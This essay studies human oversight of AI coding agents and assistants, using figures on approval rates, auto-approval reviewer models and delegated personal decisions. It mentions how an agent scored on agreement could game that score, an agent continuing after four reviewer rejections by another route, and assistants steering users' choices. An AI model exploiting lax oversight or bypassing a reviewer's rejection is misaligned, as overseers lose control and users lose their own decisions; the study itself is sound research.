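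*Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (2023) notes that researchers have done very little work on the limits of predictability in recommenders. It cites a study that found consumers' purchases were less predictable in the short run than in the long run. Such work measures how regular people's behaviour is, not whether a recommender made it more regular. Testing Russell's claim would require comparing the limit of predictability between users randomly assigned different recommenders.

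### How often people accept what a coding agent proposes

The most detailed figures on how people respond to an AI system's proposals come from coding agents, which write and run software. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to act. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports an earlier figure from Anthropic of 93%. Users reject a much larger share of the agent's plans, 39%.

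At these rates, replies to permission requests have an entropy of 0.194 bits, compared with 0.965 bits for replies to plans. An agent scored on agreement between its predictions and its principal's answers would therefore do better to ask permission to run single commands than to present the plan behind them.

Most of the requests probably concern routine commands that users want, so accurate prediction and easy tasks could explain much of the 97% approval rate. Anthropic suspects that many users also approve by reflex. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created rules that let some commands run without approval. If these rules mostly cover routine commands, the remaining requests should be harder to predict, which makes the high approval rate more surprising.

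A controlled study supports the reflex explanation. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Accurate prediction cannot explain these approvals, because the commands were deliberately dangerous. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and those who got through more requests may have been hastier from the start.

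The study also gives a rough idea of how little an approval can reveal. Suppose one command in a hundred is dangerous, and users reject 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of safe ones. Before the user replies, the uncertainty about whether a command is dangerous is 0.081 bits. The reply removes about 0.0015 bits, or less than 2%.

People who approve individual actions may still object to the result. For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts. A language model identified the pushback, which included corrections, rejections and failure reports. A failure report may mean the agent understood the request but wrote faulty code, so the figure does not measure how often the agent misjudged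 what people wanted.

A stricter definition of "correction" would help. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users from recorded sessions, counts a user's question expressing doubt about the agent's choice as a correction. It excludes new information the agent could not have had, so it doesn't treat every change of direction as a bad prediction.

Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the code the agents produced ended up in what users saved to their projects. The share was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the saved code. The researchers say the higher share could reflect better output or less scrutiny from users. People may also let an agent write everything when the task is simple, or come to accept its way of doing things.

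Some work by AI agents receives no recorded human review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 changes by coding agents that projects on the code-hosting site GitHub had accepted in May and June 2026. It found no human reviewer for 44.3% of them. The sample is small, and the person who ran the agent may have read the change without leaving a review. If an agent were rewarded for every accepted change, it would receive the same reward whether the person accepting the change had read it carefully or not at all.

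### How experience changes oversight

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that people give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

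Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which users stop checking each action and instead step in when something goes wrong. That would mean experienced users still pay attention. But they may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, or because an agent that works longer between messages gives them more opportunities. Automatic approval may have increased because the agent earned users' trust, because they tired of the requests, or because those who disliked its work stopped using it before their 750th session. Some users may also have changed a default setting that didn't suit them.

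The company's internal figures fit the first of these explanations better. Between August and December 2025, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. If staff had only become less attentive, success should not have risen. However, Claude itself rated the difficulty and success of the tasks, and staff may have learned to write better instructions.

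Studies differ on whether agents ask questions more often than people interrupt them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that interruptions were more common, occurring on 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, compared with about 3% for questions. The developers they studied were early adopters working in public, and probably differ from Claude Code's users as a whole.

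In Anthropic's sample, 35% of the agent's stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches it had proposed, and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Offering a few approaches can save the user work, but it may also narrow the options she considers.

Counting who makes each decision can miss an agent's influence on its user's choices. For Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a language model read about 400,000 sessions, listed the important decisions and attributed each one to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Leaving the details to the agent is an ordinary division of labour. But when a user picks one of two plans that the agent wrote, the transcript can record her choice without showing what she would have asked for otherwise.

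### When a model approves on the user's behalf

Developers have begun to replace many approval requests with a second model's judgement. Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same for most of its Claude apps. Auto mode is meant to allow safe actions and block risky ones. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with paid testers, far more than the testers did.

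OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature, in which a separate agent considers the user's intent and the likely effects of an action before deciding whether to allow it (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 would have required a person's approval under the old system. The reviewer approved 713 of them and rejected seven. The coding agent found another way to continue after four of the rejections, and only three actions led to a question for the user.

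Neither company describes training its reviewer on an agreement score, but one of OpenAI's tests resembles such a score. In that test, the reviewer accepted 99.1% of requests that users had already approved. A reviewer that approved everything would reach 100%, so a high score could reflect indiscriminate approval rather than good judgement of users' wishes. Trębacz and colleagues therefore also tested the reviewer on invented cases of harmful behaviour, and it rejected 90.3% of those in which an agent went too far in pursuing a task.

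These features may well prevent more harm than tired users do. They also reduce the evidence about what users want. A developer who gets three replies per 10,000 actions can hardly tell whether the reviewer still reflects users' wishes. And if users gave the original approvals without thinking, a reviewer that matches those approvals repeats their unconsidered decisions.

### Handing over personal decisions

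People also let assistants decide matters that depend on the user's own values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The study looked for three risks: that people would come to believe something false, adopt the assistant's moral judgements as their own, or let it make value-laden decisions for them. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

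Severe cases of each kind occurred in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The exact rates depend heavily on where the raters set the boundaries between severity levels. The stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but a one-level difference is enough for the model to call a case moderate that a person would call mild.

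Users who delegated decisions commonly asked what to say or do, and many accepted complete messages and plans with little or no change. An agent that predicted such a user would accept its draft would nearly always be right. Its accuracy would not show that it had steered her, because she may have had no firm view, the draft may have expressed her view well, or she may have asked for help only with messages she didn't care to write herself. Repeated use may also have taught her to accept whatever she received.

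Regret provides some evidence about which of these explanations is correct. In 0.018% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the assistant had drafted and later saying that it did not sound like them. They regard this as a lower bound, because most people who regret a message have no reason to return and tell the assistant.

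Users rated conversations with moderate or severe risks higher than average. Training on these ratings could therefore encourage an assistant to take over decisions, even without an agreement score.

An agent that chooses for people can make their recorded choices more alike, even without steering anyone. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared people's choices of films, books and podcasts with those that AI agents made for them, on a website built to resemble a recommendation service. Choices made with the agents were less distinctive and less diverse. If a developer treats an agent's picks as a person's own answers, that person will look more conventional than she is, and she will be easier to predict for a later agent trained on those records.

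### Data that would separate the explanations

To find out why users approve an agent's proposals, developers could ask a random sample of users an open question before showing them any proposal, while the agent records a prediction of their answers that is hidden from them. Other users would see the proposal as usual. The table shows the results expected under each explanation for a high approval rate.

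| Explanation | Open answer before any proposal | Response to a deliberately wrong proposal | Open answer some days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent predicts well | Matches the prediction | Rejects it | Matches the prediction |
| The user brings only easy tasks | Matches, but less often on tasks assigned at random | Rejects it | Matches the prediction |
| The user approves out of habit | Matches less often | Approves it | Matches less often |
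| The proposal changes what she wants or says | Matches less often | May approve it | Matches the proposal she saw |
| Earlier use has already changed her answers | Matches, although new users match less often | Rejects it if it conflicts with her new habits | Matches the prediction |

The experiment need not be large. If 97% of people approve a proposal but only 90% would have asked for the same thing unprompted, about 190 people in each group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It is harder to decide whether an open answer matches a prediction, because people can describe the same wish in many ways. A judge who does not know which group an answer came from could decide this.

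New users are an imperfect control group for measuring the effects of earlier use, since they may differ from people who keep using the agent. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly giving some people access several months later than others, then asking both groups the same open questions and comparing how varied their answers are.

Where a model now approves actions, developers could ask users before a session which kinds of action they would allow, then compare their answers with the model's decisions. Asking users about a random 1% of the approved requests in OpenAI's sample would add about seven questions per 10,000 actions, compared with the 720 interruptions the model replaced.
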